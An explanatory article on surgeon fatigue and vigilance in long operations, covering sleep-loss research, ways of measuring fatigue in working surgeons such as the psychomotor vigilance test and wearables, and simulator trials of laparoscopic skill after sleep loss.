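# Surgeon fatigue and sustained attention in long operations

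## What are fatigue and sustained attention, and what does a long operation demand of them?

Surgeon fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform that comes from lost sleep, the body clock or prolonged work. Surgeons on call operate through the night and often have patients booked for the next morning. A single operation can also last longer than an ordinary working day. Muscles tire too, but sore shoulders and slow reactions have different causes, and "fatigue" without a qualifier means the kind that slows reactions.

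Sustained attention, or vigilance, is the ability to stay ready over a long period to notice rare or unpredictable events. During an operation, such an event might be a small vessel starting to bleed behind a retractor, or a stitch cutting through soft tissue. A tired surgeon may still sew well but notice the bleeding late.

### Where fatigue comes from

A surgeon's fatigue can come from hours awake, several short nights in a row, the time on the surgeon's body clock, and time on task, which is how long the surgeon has worked on the current task without a break. On a bad night all four coincide. Separating them is still useful because a ten-minute pause may relieve fatigue from time on task but cannot make up for a week of five-hour nights.

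Surgeons often experience both missed nights of sleep and runs of short nights, which researchers usually study separately. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* reserves "sleep deprivation" for at least one night without sleep and uses "sleep restriction" for several short nights in a row. Laboratories have mostly studied sleep deprivation because it produces large effects quickly.

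The effects of short nights accumulate. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, 36 healthy young adults spent six hours in bed each night for a week and then stayed awake for about 40 hours. They slept an average of 5.75 hours a night during the short week, against 8.56 in a comparison week with ten hours in bed. Drawing on this work, the sleep researcher Dijk (2026) reports in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* that performance continued to decline over the week of short nights. Alertness and attention declined more than working memory, and the 40 hours awake impaired performance more than the short nights did.

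How fast attention declines depends on how little people sleep each night. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, lapses (very slow or missing responses on a reaction-time test) increased at the same rate during the first week in groups restricted to five and 6.5 hours a night. In the second week, lapses in the five-hour group increased more than twice as fast as before, while the 6.5-hour group continued at its earlier rate. Banfi, Coletto and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Surgeons Dexterity*, cite evidence that people on short sleep underestimate how far their performance has dropped.

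Sleep loss and time on task make each other's effects worse. In *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, volunteers took reaction-time tests on a Monday and a Friday. By Friday, those with a sleep debt lapsed no more than the controls during the first ten minutes of testing, but clearly more during the last ten. How sharp a surgeon feels at the first incision is therefore a poor guide to their attention in the fourth hour.

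### A surgeon at 3 a.m.

The two-process model, published in 1982 by the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély, is the standard account of how hours awake and the body clock combine. *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) traces it to experiments that forced catch-up sleep into animals' normal active hours, so that the need for sleep opposed the daily rhythm. The model combines Process S, a pressure to sleep that builds during waking and falls during sleep, with Process C, a daily rhythm that runs whether or not the person has slept. *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* describes a 1984 version by Daan, Beersma and Borbély that added two thresholds. Sleep begins when the pressure rises to the upper threshold and ends when it falls to the lower one. The body clock raises and lowers the thresholds over the day.

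A surgeon who got up at 6 a.m. and is operating on a perforated bowel at 3 a.m. has been awake for 21 hours. In the 1984 model, sleep pressure rises toward a ceiling with a time constant of 18.2 hours, so after *t* hours awake it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−t/18.2) of the distance from its waking level to that ceiling. That fraction is 58 percent at 10 p.m., 68 percent at 3 a.m. and 73 percent at 6 a.m. The rise is slowing, and sleep pressure alone would make the surgeon perform only somewhat worse at 3 a.m. than at 10 p.m.

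Alertness also depends on the body clock. Dijk and others put volunteers on artificial days far from 24 hours long, so that every combination of hours awake and clock time occurred. The drive to stay awake peaked at about 10 p.m., much later than the original model had assumed, and the drive to sleep peaked at about 5 to 6 a.m. A surgeon may therefore feel surprisingly well at 10 p.m. but lose most of the body clock's support by 3 a.m.

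Long hours awake do more harm at some times of day than at others. In an experiment that Dijk describes, volunteers lived on days of nearly 43 hours and took a timed symbol-matching test. Being awake for 25 hours impaired them little at 10 p.m., and at 6 a.m. they did fairly well if they had been up for only five to ten hours. But being awake for 20 to 25 hours at 6 a.m. impaired them badly, and chronic sleep loss amplifies the combined effect. The surgeon at 3 a.m. has already been awake that long, and a three-hour operation starting then will end at 6 a.m., the worst time of day.

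The percentages are illustrative, not measured. The 18.2-hour constant comes from slow brain waves during sleep, which Dijk shows are a poor guide to daytime performance. The waves had risen by only about 6 percent after seven six-hour nights.

### Mackworth's clock

Attention can fail without sleep loss. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). The operators were trained and had every reason to try hard, but they still missed more signals as a watch went on.

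Mackworth built a laboratory version, published in 1948, which Shalev (2022) describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one equal step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Two other groups also watched for two hours. One was waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. The other had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone, where they were to expect more signals.

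Detection dropped within the first half hour and did not recover while the watch continued. Shalev calls the decline drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on tank crews and similar teams, puts it at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline afterwards. The half-hour break fully restored performance. The telephone message also improved it sharply, but the briefing about the danger zone had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, interpret these findings to mean that a salient interruption or feedback on results helps, whereas telling people to pay attention does not.

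Psychologists call this decline in detection or speed of response during a watching task the vigilance decrement. It has since appeared in many experiments, and according to the National Academies chapter it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. Its cause is still disputed; observers may see less well, become less willing to report what they see, or stop looking.

Operating differs from watching a blank clock face, though, because the surgeon acts, sets the pace and can see the results. Hemmerich and colleagues would reserve "vigilance" for watching for rare events, as when driving on an empty highway, and "sustained attention" for constant processing, as when driving in city traffic at rush hour. Most writers use the terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful for surgery because much of an operation requires constant processing.

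Desmond and Hancock (2001), in *Active and Passive Fatigue States*, draw a matching distinction between two kinds of fatigue. They define active fatigue as the result of continuously adjusting one's movements to a task over a prolonged period. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system with few or no responses to make, through hours of "doing what appears to be nothing at all". They had drivers in mind, and expected automation to replace active fatigue with passive.

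*Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) compared the two kinds of fatigue in undergraduates using a driving simulator. One group had to keep correcting the steering against frequent wind gusts, while another sat in a fully automated car and watched for a warning of failure. The gusts left drivers distressed and overloaded, but only the automated drive slowed their braking and steering in an emergency. It also made a crash more likely. The participants were not professionals, and their drives were short compared with operations, but the result suggests that fatigue can be more dangerous in the easier task.

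### Inside a long operation

Removing the head of the pancreas for cancer often takes five hours or more, and the mix of manual skill, judgment and watchfulness it requires changes during the operation. Before the first cut, the surgeon's work is nearly all checking. The anesthesiologist puts the patient to sleep and places the lines for drugs and monitoring. The team positions the patient, then stops to confirm the patient's identity, the operation and what might go wrong.

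Opening the abdomen is routine manual work. The surgeon then has to judge whether the cancer has spread, by looking and feeling for it, and will usually abandon the removal if it has. The dissection that follows is the most demanding part. The surgeon frees the pancreas from large veins that can bleed heavily within seconds if they tear, and has to decide whether the tumor will come away from them. Once the surgeon cuts through the pancreas, the team has to finish the operation. Hand skill and judgment are hard to separate at this stage because each small movement depends on what the surgeon thinks lies underneath.

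Once the specimen is out, a pathologist may examine its edges for cancer while the surgeon waits. The surgeon then sews the remaining pancreas, the bile duct and the stomach to the small bowel. This is fine, repetitive stitching several hours into the operation, and a leak from the pancreatic join is among the complications surgeons fear most. There are fewer large decisions at this stage, but someone has to notice if a single stitch hasn't held. At the end, the surgeon checks for bleeding and the nurses count the swabs, needles and instruments. A resident (a doctor still in specialist training) often closes the wound while the attending surgeon, who is fully qualified and responsible for the patient, supervises or steps away. The work is easy, but everyone wants to be finished, and an error such as a swab left inside the patient can go unnoticed.

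The attending surgeon works with a team. One or two assistants, often residents, hold tissue aside or steer a camera. A scrub nurse or technician passes instruments, and a circulating nurse outside the sterile area fetches supplies and keeps the records. The anesthesiologist or a nurse anesthetist monitors the patient's breathing, circulation and depth of anesthesia throughout. During heart surgery, a perfusionist runs the heart-lung machine. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon usually sits at a console a few steps from the patient, and an assistant at the table changes the instruments.

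Fatigue varies across this group. Nurses and anesthesia staff commonly relieve one another in a long case, while the attending surgeon usually stays. The surgeon's fatigue is mostly active. An assistant who holds a retractor for two hours is closer to Mackworth's observers, as is an attending surgeon who watches a resident operate or a robot carry out a step by itself.

### Why the hands may hold up

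Practice changes how much attention a movement needs. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practiced a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became fast and nearly effortless. Their performance then stayed stable through a long watch, and declined only in tasks that still took deliberate effort. Tying knots may be similarly effortless for an experienced surgeon, who has tied many thousands of them. Sleep loss also seems to make people fall back on habitual actions in place of goal-directed ones, and it impairs creative thinking more than rule-following, according to *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults*. Habits work well enough for routine steps, but not when a patient's anatomy is unusual.

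Some surgical evidence is consistent with this. Banfi and colleagues describe an early study by Goldman and others that filmed 33 operations, five of them by a surgeon who had slept less than two hours. In those five, the surgeon was indecisive, and poorly planned maneuvers took up more than 30 percent of the operating time. In another study from their review, one experienced surgeon joined cut arteries in 48 rats. After sleep loss, the dexterity scores did not change significantly, but the scores for spatial ability and leaks got worse. On the study's other rating scale, every score got worse, including the one for unnecessary movements, so manual skill may have suffered too. Both results are weak evidence because the study tested only one surgeon.

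Dijk reports that simple alertness is much more sensitive to sleep loss than working memory is. Sleep loss is therefore more likely to harm a surgeon's judgment by weakening attention than by impairing complex reasoning directly. A tired surgeon could still reason about a bleeding vessel but would be slow to notice it.

The main question about surgeon fatigue is whether it harms patients. *A well-rested scalpel* (Le, Dadam and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one-third of clinical studies find more complications when surgeons are tired, while others find no significant difference in complications or deaths. Surgeons may make up for their fatigue with effort and experience, or colleagues may catch their slips. Deaths and complications also depend heavily on how ill the patient was to begin with, so they may be too coarse a measure to detect the effects of a slower or less decisive operation,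 and some real harm may go uncounted.

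## How can fatigue be measured in a working surgeon?

To link complications to fatigue, researchers need to know which surgeons were tired. The duty roster is a poor guide because it shows who worked a night but not how much they slept. In *Objective Assessment of Fitness to Perform (FTOP) After Surgical Night Shifts* (2019), a Dutch study, residents slept an average of 1.7 hours during a night on call, while attending surgeons slept 5.4. Researchers have therefore tried to measure fatigue in surgeons themselves by testing their reactions, asking how alert they feel, tracking their sleep, or recording signals from their bodies and instruments. Factors other than fatigue also affect each of these measures.

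### The psychomotor vigilance test

The most widely used test is the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), which David Dinges and John Powell proposed in 1985. The person watches an empty box on a screen. After a random wait of two to ten seconds, a millisecond counter starts in the box, and the person presses a button to stop it. The reaction time stays on the screen for one second, and the cycle repeats for ten minutes. Because the waits are random, the person can't press in rhythm and has to stay ready throughout. People barely improve with practice, so researchers can repeat the test before and after a night on call.

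*Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss* (Basner and Dinges, 2011) sets out rules for scoring the test. A press before the counter appears, or less than 100 milliseconds after, is a false start. A response that takes 500 milliseconds or more is a lapse. After 30 seconds without a press, a sound rouses the person, and the response counts as a 30-second lapse. To get response speed, researchers divide 1,000 by each reaction time in milliseconds and average the results.

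In a made-up series of eight presses, the reaction times are 250, 240, 80, 260, 380, 620, 250 and 2,000 milliseconds. The 80 is a false start and is excluded. Of the seven valid responses, two are lapses (620 and 2,000). The mean reaction time is 571 milliseconds, although five of the seven took less than 400. The speeds are 4.00, 4.17, 3.85, 2.63, 1.61, 4.00 and 0.50 responses per second, which average 2.97.

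If the last response had taken ten seconds instead of two, the mean reaction time would triple to 1,714 milliseconds, but the speed would fall only to 2.91 and the number of lapses would stay at two. Because one long lapse can greatly raise the mean, Basner and Dinges recommend reporting speed and lapses. They compared ten ways of scoring the test in 31 people who stayed awake for 33 hours and 43 people who spent only four hours in bed for five nights. For each score, they divided the average change within a person by the standard deviation of those changes. Measures based on lapses and speed had ratios of 1.59 to 1.94 after the night without sleep and 0.88 to 1.21 after the short nights. Mean and median reaction times had lower ratios, yet about 40 percent of the 141 PVT papers they surveyed reported the mean.

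Sleep loss slows responses overall, but its most typical effect is to scatter very slow responses among quick ones. The usual explanation is that the drive to fall asleep competes from moment to moment with the effort to stay alert. A tired surgeon can therefore seem fully alert to a colleague who talks to them for a minute.

Ten minutes is a long time for a surgeon to spend on a test between cases. Basner, Mollicone and Dinges (2011), in *Validity and Sensitivity of a Brief Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT-B)*, cut the test to three minutes and the waits to between one and four seconds. People responded faster on this version, so they lowered the threshold for a lapse to 355 milliseconds, which would make the 380-millisecond response in the series above a lapse. The shorter test took 70 percent less time, but the effects of sleep loss were about 23 percent smaller on average than on the ten-minute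 test. Versions lasting two minutes or 90 seconds had already proved too insensitive, since even a very sleepy person can perform normally for a short time by trying harder.

The surgeon has to stop operating to take any version of the test, so it can show how alert someone was before and after a case, but not during it. Researchers have used a method closer to the real task with anesthesiologists, lighting an alarm lamp during a case and timing the response.

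### Before and after a night on call

Few studies have given surgeons the PVT before and after a night on call. *Sleepy Surgeons* (Trinity College Dublin, 2021) describes one that tested both trainees and attending surgeons. *Problem of sleep deprivation in surgeons highlighted in new study* (Mulholland, 2021) reports that it included 20 doctors at a single hospital. Their performance on cognitive tests, including the PVT, got worse as sleep loss increased, and experience did not protect them.

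The researchers also used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to measure how long each doctor took to fall asleep when given the chance. All of them fell asleep quickly even before the shift, when they should have been rested. If surgeons are already tired before call, comparing their results before and after it understates their fatigue.

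Studies of other doctors found similar results. Medical Xpress' *Anesthesiologist reaction time increased after night call* (2016) reports slower PVT responses in 23 anesthesiologists after a 17-hour call, especially in those who tended to cope with stress by avoidance. In *Neurobehavioral performance of residents after heavy night call vs after alcohol ingestion*, pediatric residents took an average of 242.5 milliseconds to respond after heavy call and 225.9 after light call. That 17-millisecond difference would hardly matter in an operating room, but the residents' speed in a driving simulator also varied 71 percent more after heavy call, which suggests a larger loss of steady attention.

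The Dutch study used a different test, in which the doctor tracks a moving target and the difficulty adapts to their performance. The scores of 103 residents fell by an average of 1.17 points overnight, while those of 59 attending surgeons did not change significantly. *Assessment of Fitness to Perform using a validated self-test* (Tummers, Huizinga and van Pampus, 2021) gives 1.37 points as the drop caused by a blood alcohol level of 0.06 percent, so the residents' average drop was slightly smaller. The attending surgeons' result is weak evidence on whether experience protects against sleep loss, because most of them had slept for much of the night. Their performance did fall below the alcohol threshold by a third successive call.

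### Asking the surgeon

Sleepiness scales are free and take seconds to complete. The Karolinska scale rates how sleepy a person feels at that moment, in nine steps from extremely alert to fighting sleep. The Epworth scale asks how likely a person is to doze off in eight everyday situations, so it measures habitual sleepiness and would miss the effect of one bad night.

Surgeons' self-ratings provide some information. In *Impact of sleep deficiency on surgical performance*, Quan, Landrigan and colleagues had 60 attending surgeons rate their alertness from 0 to 100 after each operation. Lower ratings were associated with longer procedures, but the direction of cause is uncertain because a slow, frustrating operation could itself make a surgeon feel less alert.

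Self-ratings and test scores often disagree. After a night on call, the Dutch residents rated their alertness 13 points lower, well beyond the 8.17 points that correspond to the alcohol threshold. Their tracking scores had not dropped that far, and individual residents' ratings did not correlate with their scores. People tend to underestimate long-term sleep loss, so surgeons who have it may instead understate their fatigue, which would make a rating scale least reliable for those who most need checking.

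### Sleep trackers and predictive models

An actigraph is a wrist-worn motion sensor used to estimate sleep from stillness. Newer wearables also measure heart rate and breathing. In the largest study of surgeons to use one, *What Happens on Call Doesn't Stay on Call* (2023), Coleman, Robinson and colleagues followed 224 trauma and emergency surgeons for six months and recorded 34,135 days, including 4,389 nights on call in the hospital. The surgeons slept 3.67 hours on call and 6.57 hours on other nights. On their nights off, they slept slightly less than people of the same age who wore the same device, so they were not making up the lost sleep. In an earlier study, which Coleman presented and The Hospitalist reported, sleep patterns took three nights to return to normal after being on call.

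The device correctly identifies about 95 percent of sleep and 89 percent of wakefulness. If a surgeon lay still but awake for three hours, waiting for the phone to ring, it would record about 20 minutes of sleep. This error is small compared with the three hours of sleep lost on call. A larger concern is that the surgeons were volunteers, who may have joined because they slept badly. Two of the researchers also worked for the manufacturer, though the company had no part in designing the study.

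A tracker may add little to a questionnaire for measuring average sleep. *Insomnia*, a review of residents' sleep on nights off call, found means of 6.1 hours in studies with actigraphs and 6.6 in studies with questionnaires, a difference that was not significant. Trackers are more useful for timing and regularity, which people remember poorly. The limbic's *Surgeon 'social jet lag' poses safety risk for patients* reports that researchers have used actigraphy to relate surgeons' irregular sleep to their patients' outcomes. Glasgow's *Pilot Program Uses Data, Coaching, to Address Trauma Surgeon Burnout* describes an eight-week program in Colorado, under way in August 2026, that combines wearables with individual coaching to change surgeons' habits.

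A tracker records sleep but doesn't measure how sleep loss affects performance. Predictive models try to estimate that effect. In *Surgeon fatigue* (2012), 27 orthopedic residents at two hospitals recorded their sleep and waking for at least two weeks. The SAFTE model (sleep, activity, fatigue and task effectiveness) then used these records to predict their mental effectiveness for each waking hour. SAFTE works much like the two-process model.

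ECRI's *Surgical Residents Fatigued during Half of Their Time Awake, Study Finds* (2012) reports that the model estimated the residents were below 80 percent effectiveness for 48 percent of their waking time. They were below 70 percent, which the researchers equated with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent, for 27 percent of it. The model also predicted a 22 percent higher risk of error than in well-rested people. All these figures were calculated from sleep times, not from counts of actual mistakes. The model also gives the same prediction for any two residents with the same sleep, although people differ widely in how well they tolerate losing it. A model like this can therefore show which rotations leave too little time for sleep, but not whether a particular resident is fit to operate on a given morning.

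### The heart: arousal is not fatigue

The time between heartbeats varies slightly, and usually varies less under stress. Chest straps and watches can record this heart rate variability throughout an operation without interrupting the surgeon, which makes it attractive as a measure of fatigue. *Stress and autonomic response to sleep deprivation in medical residents* (Morales, Yáñez and colleagues, 2019) compared 40 residents who had worked a 24-hour call with 18 who had worked a normal day. Heart rate variability changed differently in the two groups, but so did mood, cognitive performance and the stress hormone cortisol. A night on call is both sleepless and stressful, so the heart data alone cannot show whether lost sleep or stress caused the change.

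*Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications* (2025) shows that it would be misleading to treat arousal as impairment. In four university hospitals in Lyon, 38 attending surgeons wore chest monitors during 793 operations. The researchers calculated the ratio of slower to faster fluctuations in heart rhythm over the first five minutes of each operation, and took a higher ratio as a sign of more stress. They compared each ratio with the same surgeon's median, so a naturally tense surgeon did not count as stressed every time.

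More stress at the start went with fewer major complications, after adjustment for the patient's risk, the time of incision and other factors (odds ratio 0.63, 95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.98). Deaths and long stays in intensive care also tended to be less common with more stress, but those results were compatible with no effect. The finding on complications only just reached statistical significance, and physiologists dispute how well the ratio used to measure stress reflects it. Still, an alarm set to go off at high arousal would have sounded more often in the operations that went better. Perhaps the more stressed surgeons were better prepared for what was coming. Fatigue could lower arousal if it makes a surgeon drowsy, or raise it if the surgeon has to work harder to keep up.

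Experience also changes the heart's response. In *Mental Stress Assessment and Clinical Application of Wearable Devices as Evaluable Outcomes*, the heart rate of one surgeon new to robotic prostate removal fell steadily over successive cases, while a surgeon with more than 200 cases showed no such trend. Perrone, Earley and colleagues (2024), in *Physiologic readiness and subjective workload of performing operations*, found no association between commercial "recovery scores" based on heart rate variability and how demanding 66 surgeons and trainees found their operations.

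### Eyes and brain

Sleepy people blink differently, their eyelids droop, their pupils fluctuate in size, and their eyes jump more slowly from one point to another. 2 Minute Medicine describes a study in which 12 surgical residents wore an eye tracker before and after a 24-hour call. Their eye movements were slower after the call, but their performance on simulated keyhole surgery did not change. Eye movements may therefore show fatigue before surgical performance declines, though a study of 12 people could easily have missed a modest loss of skill. In an operating room, pupils also react to bright lights and mental effort, and surgeons blink less when they concentrate on a screen.

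EEG is the most direct measure of sleepiness because the brain's rhythms slow as a person drifts toward sleep. But the electrodes also pick up movement and muscle activity, and there is a lot of both during an operation. Wei, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal physiological correlates of surgeon stress in live robot-assisted surgery*, recorded EEG with wireless sensors, along with heart and muscle activity, from seven senior urologists, each during one live robotic operation. Afterwards, each surgeon watched the video, marked the moments when their stress had changed and rated it from 0 to 9.

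This produced 151 rated moments, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery*. At moments surgeons recalled as more stressful, a brain pattern linked to arousal increased, the upper shoulder muscles tensed, and heart rate rose and became less variable. The study shows that such recordings can be made during real operations. But moments from the same surgeon resemble one another, so data from seven people are weak evidence of how others would respond. The surgeons also rated stress, not fatigue, and a fatigue detector would need recordings from operations in which surgeons were known to be tired.

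*A Multi-Level Physiological Validation Framework for HRV-Derived Surrogate Stress Labels* (2026) notes that continuous psychological ratings are impractical during surgery, so developers train their software on substitute labels derived from heart rate variability. Software trained this way can match those labels closely and still misjudge the surgeon's stress.

### Reading fatigue from the robot

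A surgical robot already records every movement of its instruments. *A System for Surgeon Fatigue Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2025) uses these records from the da Vinci robot. The system monitors blink rate, collisions between instruments, and how the surgeon uses the space available for moving the hand controls. A small camera in the console films the eyes, so the surgeon wears nothing extra.

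The system flags a collision when the instrument tips are less than 2 centimeters apart and at least one is moving with a jerk above a set limit. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it is high when a movement starts or stops abruptly. The jerk limit is necessary because instruments work close together all the time. Even so, a surgeon who pulls a knot tight with a quick tug might meet both conditions without a collision.

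The developers tested the system by acting out fatigue. They blinked less, moved tools abruptly and used the workspace poorly, and the system raised alerts as designed. They did not run a study with tired surgeons. The test shows that the software detects the signs its developers chose, but not whether tired surgeons produce those signs more often than rested surgeons do in a difficult operation.

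### How many alerts would be false?

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alerts if surgeons were seldom impaired. Suppose a hospital screens surgeons before 1,000 operations, and the surgeon is impaired in 20 of them. A detector that flags 90 percent of impaired surgeons and clears 90 percent of the others would raise 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones.

The detector flags 18 of those 20 and misses two. It also flags 98 of the 980 unimpaired surgeons. The hospital gets 116 alerts, and 98 of them, or 84 percent, are false. In general, if *p* is the share of surgeons who are impaired, *s* the share of impaired surgeons the detector flags and *c* the share of unimpaired surgeons it clears, the share of alerts that are false is

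(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) / [(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

Raising *c* to 99 percent would cut the share of alerts that are false to about 35 percent. Screening only surgeons who had worked the night before would also lower it. If 20 percent of them were impaired, the original detector would give 180 true alerts and 80 false ones per 1,000 operations, so 31 percent of alerts would be false.

Continuous monitoring makes false alerts more likely because each check can be wrong. With a check every ten minutes, a five-hour operation has 30 checks. If the errors were independent, 96 percent of unimpaired surgeons would get at least one false alert. In practice the errors would cluster in certain people, such as surgeons who naturally blink little, so fewer surgeons would get a false alert but some would get many.

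## What does lost sleep do to surgical skill on a simulator?

It is hard to tell from real operations whether tired surgeons operate worse, because patients differ and a surgeon cannot do the same operation on the same patient both rested and tired. On a simulator, researchers can set the same task in both conditions. Most have chosen laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and watches them on a screen.

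### What simulators record

A box trainer is a box with a camera inside and openings for real laparoscopic instruments. The surgeon uses the instruments to move small objects from peg to peg, cut out a circle or tie a knot. A virtual-reality simulator shows computer-generated instruments and targets, and tracks the handles the surgeon holds. With either, researchers can record how long a task takes and how many errors the surgeon makes.

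Newer equipment also measures motion and force. *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance* (Bereuter, Fries and colleagues, 2026) defines path length as the total distance the instrument tips travel. The software calculates it by adding the straight-line distances between successive recorded positions. Speed is the average rate of that travel, and motion volume is the size of the space that contains every recorded position of a tip. Sensors under the task measure peak and average force, in newtons, while the surgeon presses or pulls. A longer path usually means wasted movement, and too much force can tear tissue. A short path is harder to interpret because it may reflect either skill or caution.

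### The early experiments

In *Effect of sleep deprivation on surgeons' dexterity on laparoscopy simulator*, Taffinder, McManus and colleagues (1998) tested six residents on MIST-VR, a virtual-reality simulator of simple laparoscopic movements. Banfi and colleagues report that the residents made 20 percent more errors and took 14 percent longer after losing sleep than after an undisturbed night. The less the residents slept, the more errors they made and the longer they took. Taffinder and colleagues attributed this more to increased stress than to drowsiness.

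Three years later, Grantcharov, Bardram and colleagues (2001), in *Laparoscopic performance after one night on call in a surgical department*, used the same simulator with 14 trainees in Denmark. Each trainee practiced six tasks nine times. The researchers then scored them once during a normal working day and once at 9:30 a.m. after a night on call, in which they slept a median of 1.5 hours. The trainees were slower after the night on call in five of the six tasks. In the most complex task, their time rose from 18.2 to 23.8 seconds, their errors from 1.4 to 3.5 and their unnecessary movements from 6.1 to 8.2. They got worse even though the rested test seems to have come first, so practice should have helped them in the tired one.

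Eastridge and others (2003) tested 35 surgical residents before call, on call while still rested, and post-call. *Assessment of surgeon fatigue by surgical simulators* (Tuwairqi, Selter and Sikder, 2015) reports that the study also found more errors post-call.

None of these experiments could show whether lost sleep had impaired hand skill or thinking. Kahol and others (2008) tried to separate the two with a simulator that gave touch feedback and recorded hand movements. Roughly speaking, going to the wrong target is a cognitive error, even if the hand moves smoothly, and reaching the right target shakily is an error of hand skill. After being on call, the 37 residents made more cognitive errors and did worse in exercises that tested memory, attention and coordination between the senses. Their hand skill also declined in exercises that required both thought and movement.

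Later work seems to support this. Tuwairqi and colleagues found that all six of the simulator studies that examined thinking reported a decline with fatigue, whereas half of the 18 that examined technical skill found harm and half did not. The six are not fully independent, though, because Kahol took part in four of them, all with the same type of simulator. The other two were drug trials in sleep-deprived people. In *Laparoscopic Skills and Cognitive Function are not Affected in Surgeons*, however, Amirian, Andersen and colleagues tested 30 surgeons in Denmark at 8 a.m. before call and at 4 a.m. on call, and found no decline in laparoscopic skill or in scores on a test of attention. Practice may have hidden a decline in attention, since another group that used the same test saw scores improve steadily from one session to the next.

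### When tired people do just as well

Some of the null results come from randomized trials. Tomasko, Pauli and colleagues (2011), in *Sleep deprivation increases cognitive workload during simulated surgical tasks*, trained 31 students to an expert standard and randomly assigned them to a normal night or a 24-hour shift. The sleep-deprived students slept less than two hours. They performed the familiar task as well as the others and learned a new one just as quickly, but they rated the mental workload higher.

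Tomasko took the workload ratings as a sign that the students were at their limit and would have coped less well with a crisis, according to Penn State Health News' *Physician lack of sleep*. That is plausible, but the trial did not include a crisis. MDedge reports that the students also had a second task, counting flashes of a yellow disk in the corner of the screen, and did it about as well sleep-deprived as rested (4.5 errors against 4.6). But when sleep-deprived, they lost the ability to estimate how long a task would take. This could matter to a surgeon who has to keep track of how long an artery has been clamped.

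*The impact of sleep deprivation on product quality and procedure effectiveness* (2005) describes a randomized trial with a more realistic task, sewing up a perforated ulcer in a foam stomach. Surgeons who had slept 1.5 hours after a 24-hour shift did as well as those who had slept 6.5 hours and worked an ordinary day.

Practice confounds many of the other studies. If everyone takes the rested test first, they have had more practice by the time they take the tired one. Leff and others tested 21 residents after each of seven consecutive nights on duty. The residents performed worst after the first night and then returned to their original level. They may have adapted to working nights or kept getting better at the simulator.

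*A systematic review of sleep deprivation and technical skill in surgery* (2020) covers 33 simulator studies and estimates the probable loss of technical performance at 11.9 to 32 percent. The range combines very different tasks and scores, so it is a poor guide to how much any particular surgeon's performance would decline.

### The Dresden trial

In a trial published in May 2026, Bereuter and colleagues had 55 medical students and 20 surgeons at the university hospital in Dresden do three tasks in a box trainer twice, once rested and once short of sleep. They randomized the order of the sessions so that practice would not bias the comparison. The students had no laparoscopic experience and trained to a set standard beforehand.

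The students followed a set routine for their sleepless night. They got up by 8 a.m., walked at least 4,000 steps by 6 p.m. and another 2,000 by midnight, took two online surgery exams and had no caffeine. The surgeons worked a real shift that began at 10 a.m. The researchers scheduled the tired session for between 1 and 2 a.m., when the students had been awake for a median of 19 hours and the surgeons for 17. The rested session took place in the morning, at least 24 hours after any night shift.

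The surgeons' median results were as follows, with the rested figure first. An asterisk marks a difference that reached statistical significance.

| Measure | Peg transfer | Circle cutting | Suture and knot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 142 → 192* | 144 → 168* | 265 → 241 |
| Speed of dominant hand (cm/s) | 7.4 → 3.1* | 7.1 → 3.0* | 5.2 → 2.8* |
| Total path length (cm) | 1,458 → 1,275 | 1,073 → 731* | 1,503 → 970* |
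| Motion volume of dominant hand (cm³) | 81.1 → 10.3* | 77.8 → 10.3* | 57.6 → 7.3* |
| Peak force (N) | 2.4 → 2.3 | 2.4 → 3.0 | 2.8 → 2.5 |
| Mean force (N) | 0.71 → 0.65* | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.70 |

Tired surgeons took 35 percent longer on peg transfer and 17 percent longer on circle cutting. An observer who did not know when the surgeons were tired found no significant difference in errors on any task. The students changed less. When tired, they were slightly slower with their non-dominant hand in all three tasks, but they finished circle cutting faster (173 seconds versus 196) without making significantly more errors.

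Bereuter and colleagues suggest that tired surgeons compensated, perhaps unconsciously, by making smaller and slower movements to avoid mistakes. But some of the motion figures are hard to believe. In peg transfer, the motion volume, which is the space the dominant hand's instrument covered, shrank to an eighth, although the pegs were in the same places. Motion volume includes every recorded position, so a few stray readings, or one withdrawal of the instrument, could inflate it. Even among rested students, the middle half of the readings for this task ran from 5.9 to 67.3 cubic centimeters. A tracking fault could produce that spread, and it would also distort speed and path length. The completion times are more trustworthy because they do not depend on the tracking.

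The number of comparisons is another problem. The table has 18, and the researchers made six more for the surgeons' other hand. If there were no real effects, about one of the 24 would come out significant by chance. A strict correction would require a *p*-value below about 0.002. The slowing in peg transfer meets that threshold (*p* < 0.001), but the slowing in circle cutting (*p* = 0.015) and the students' faster cutting (*p* = 0.048) do not.

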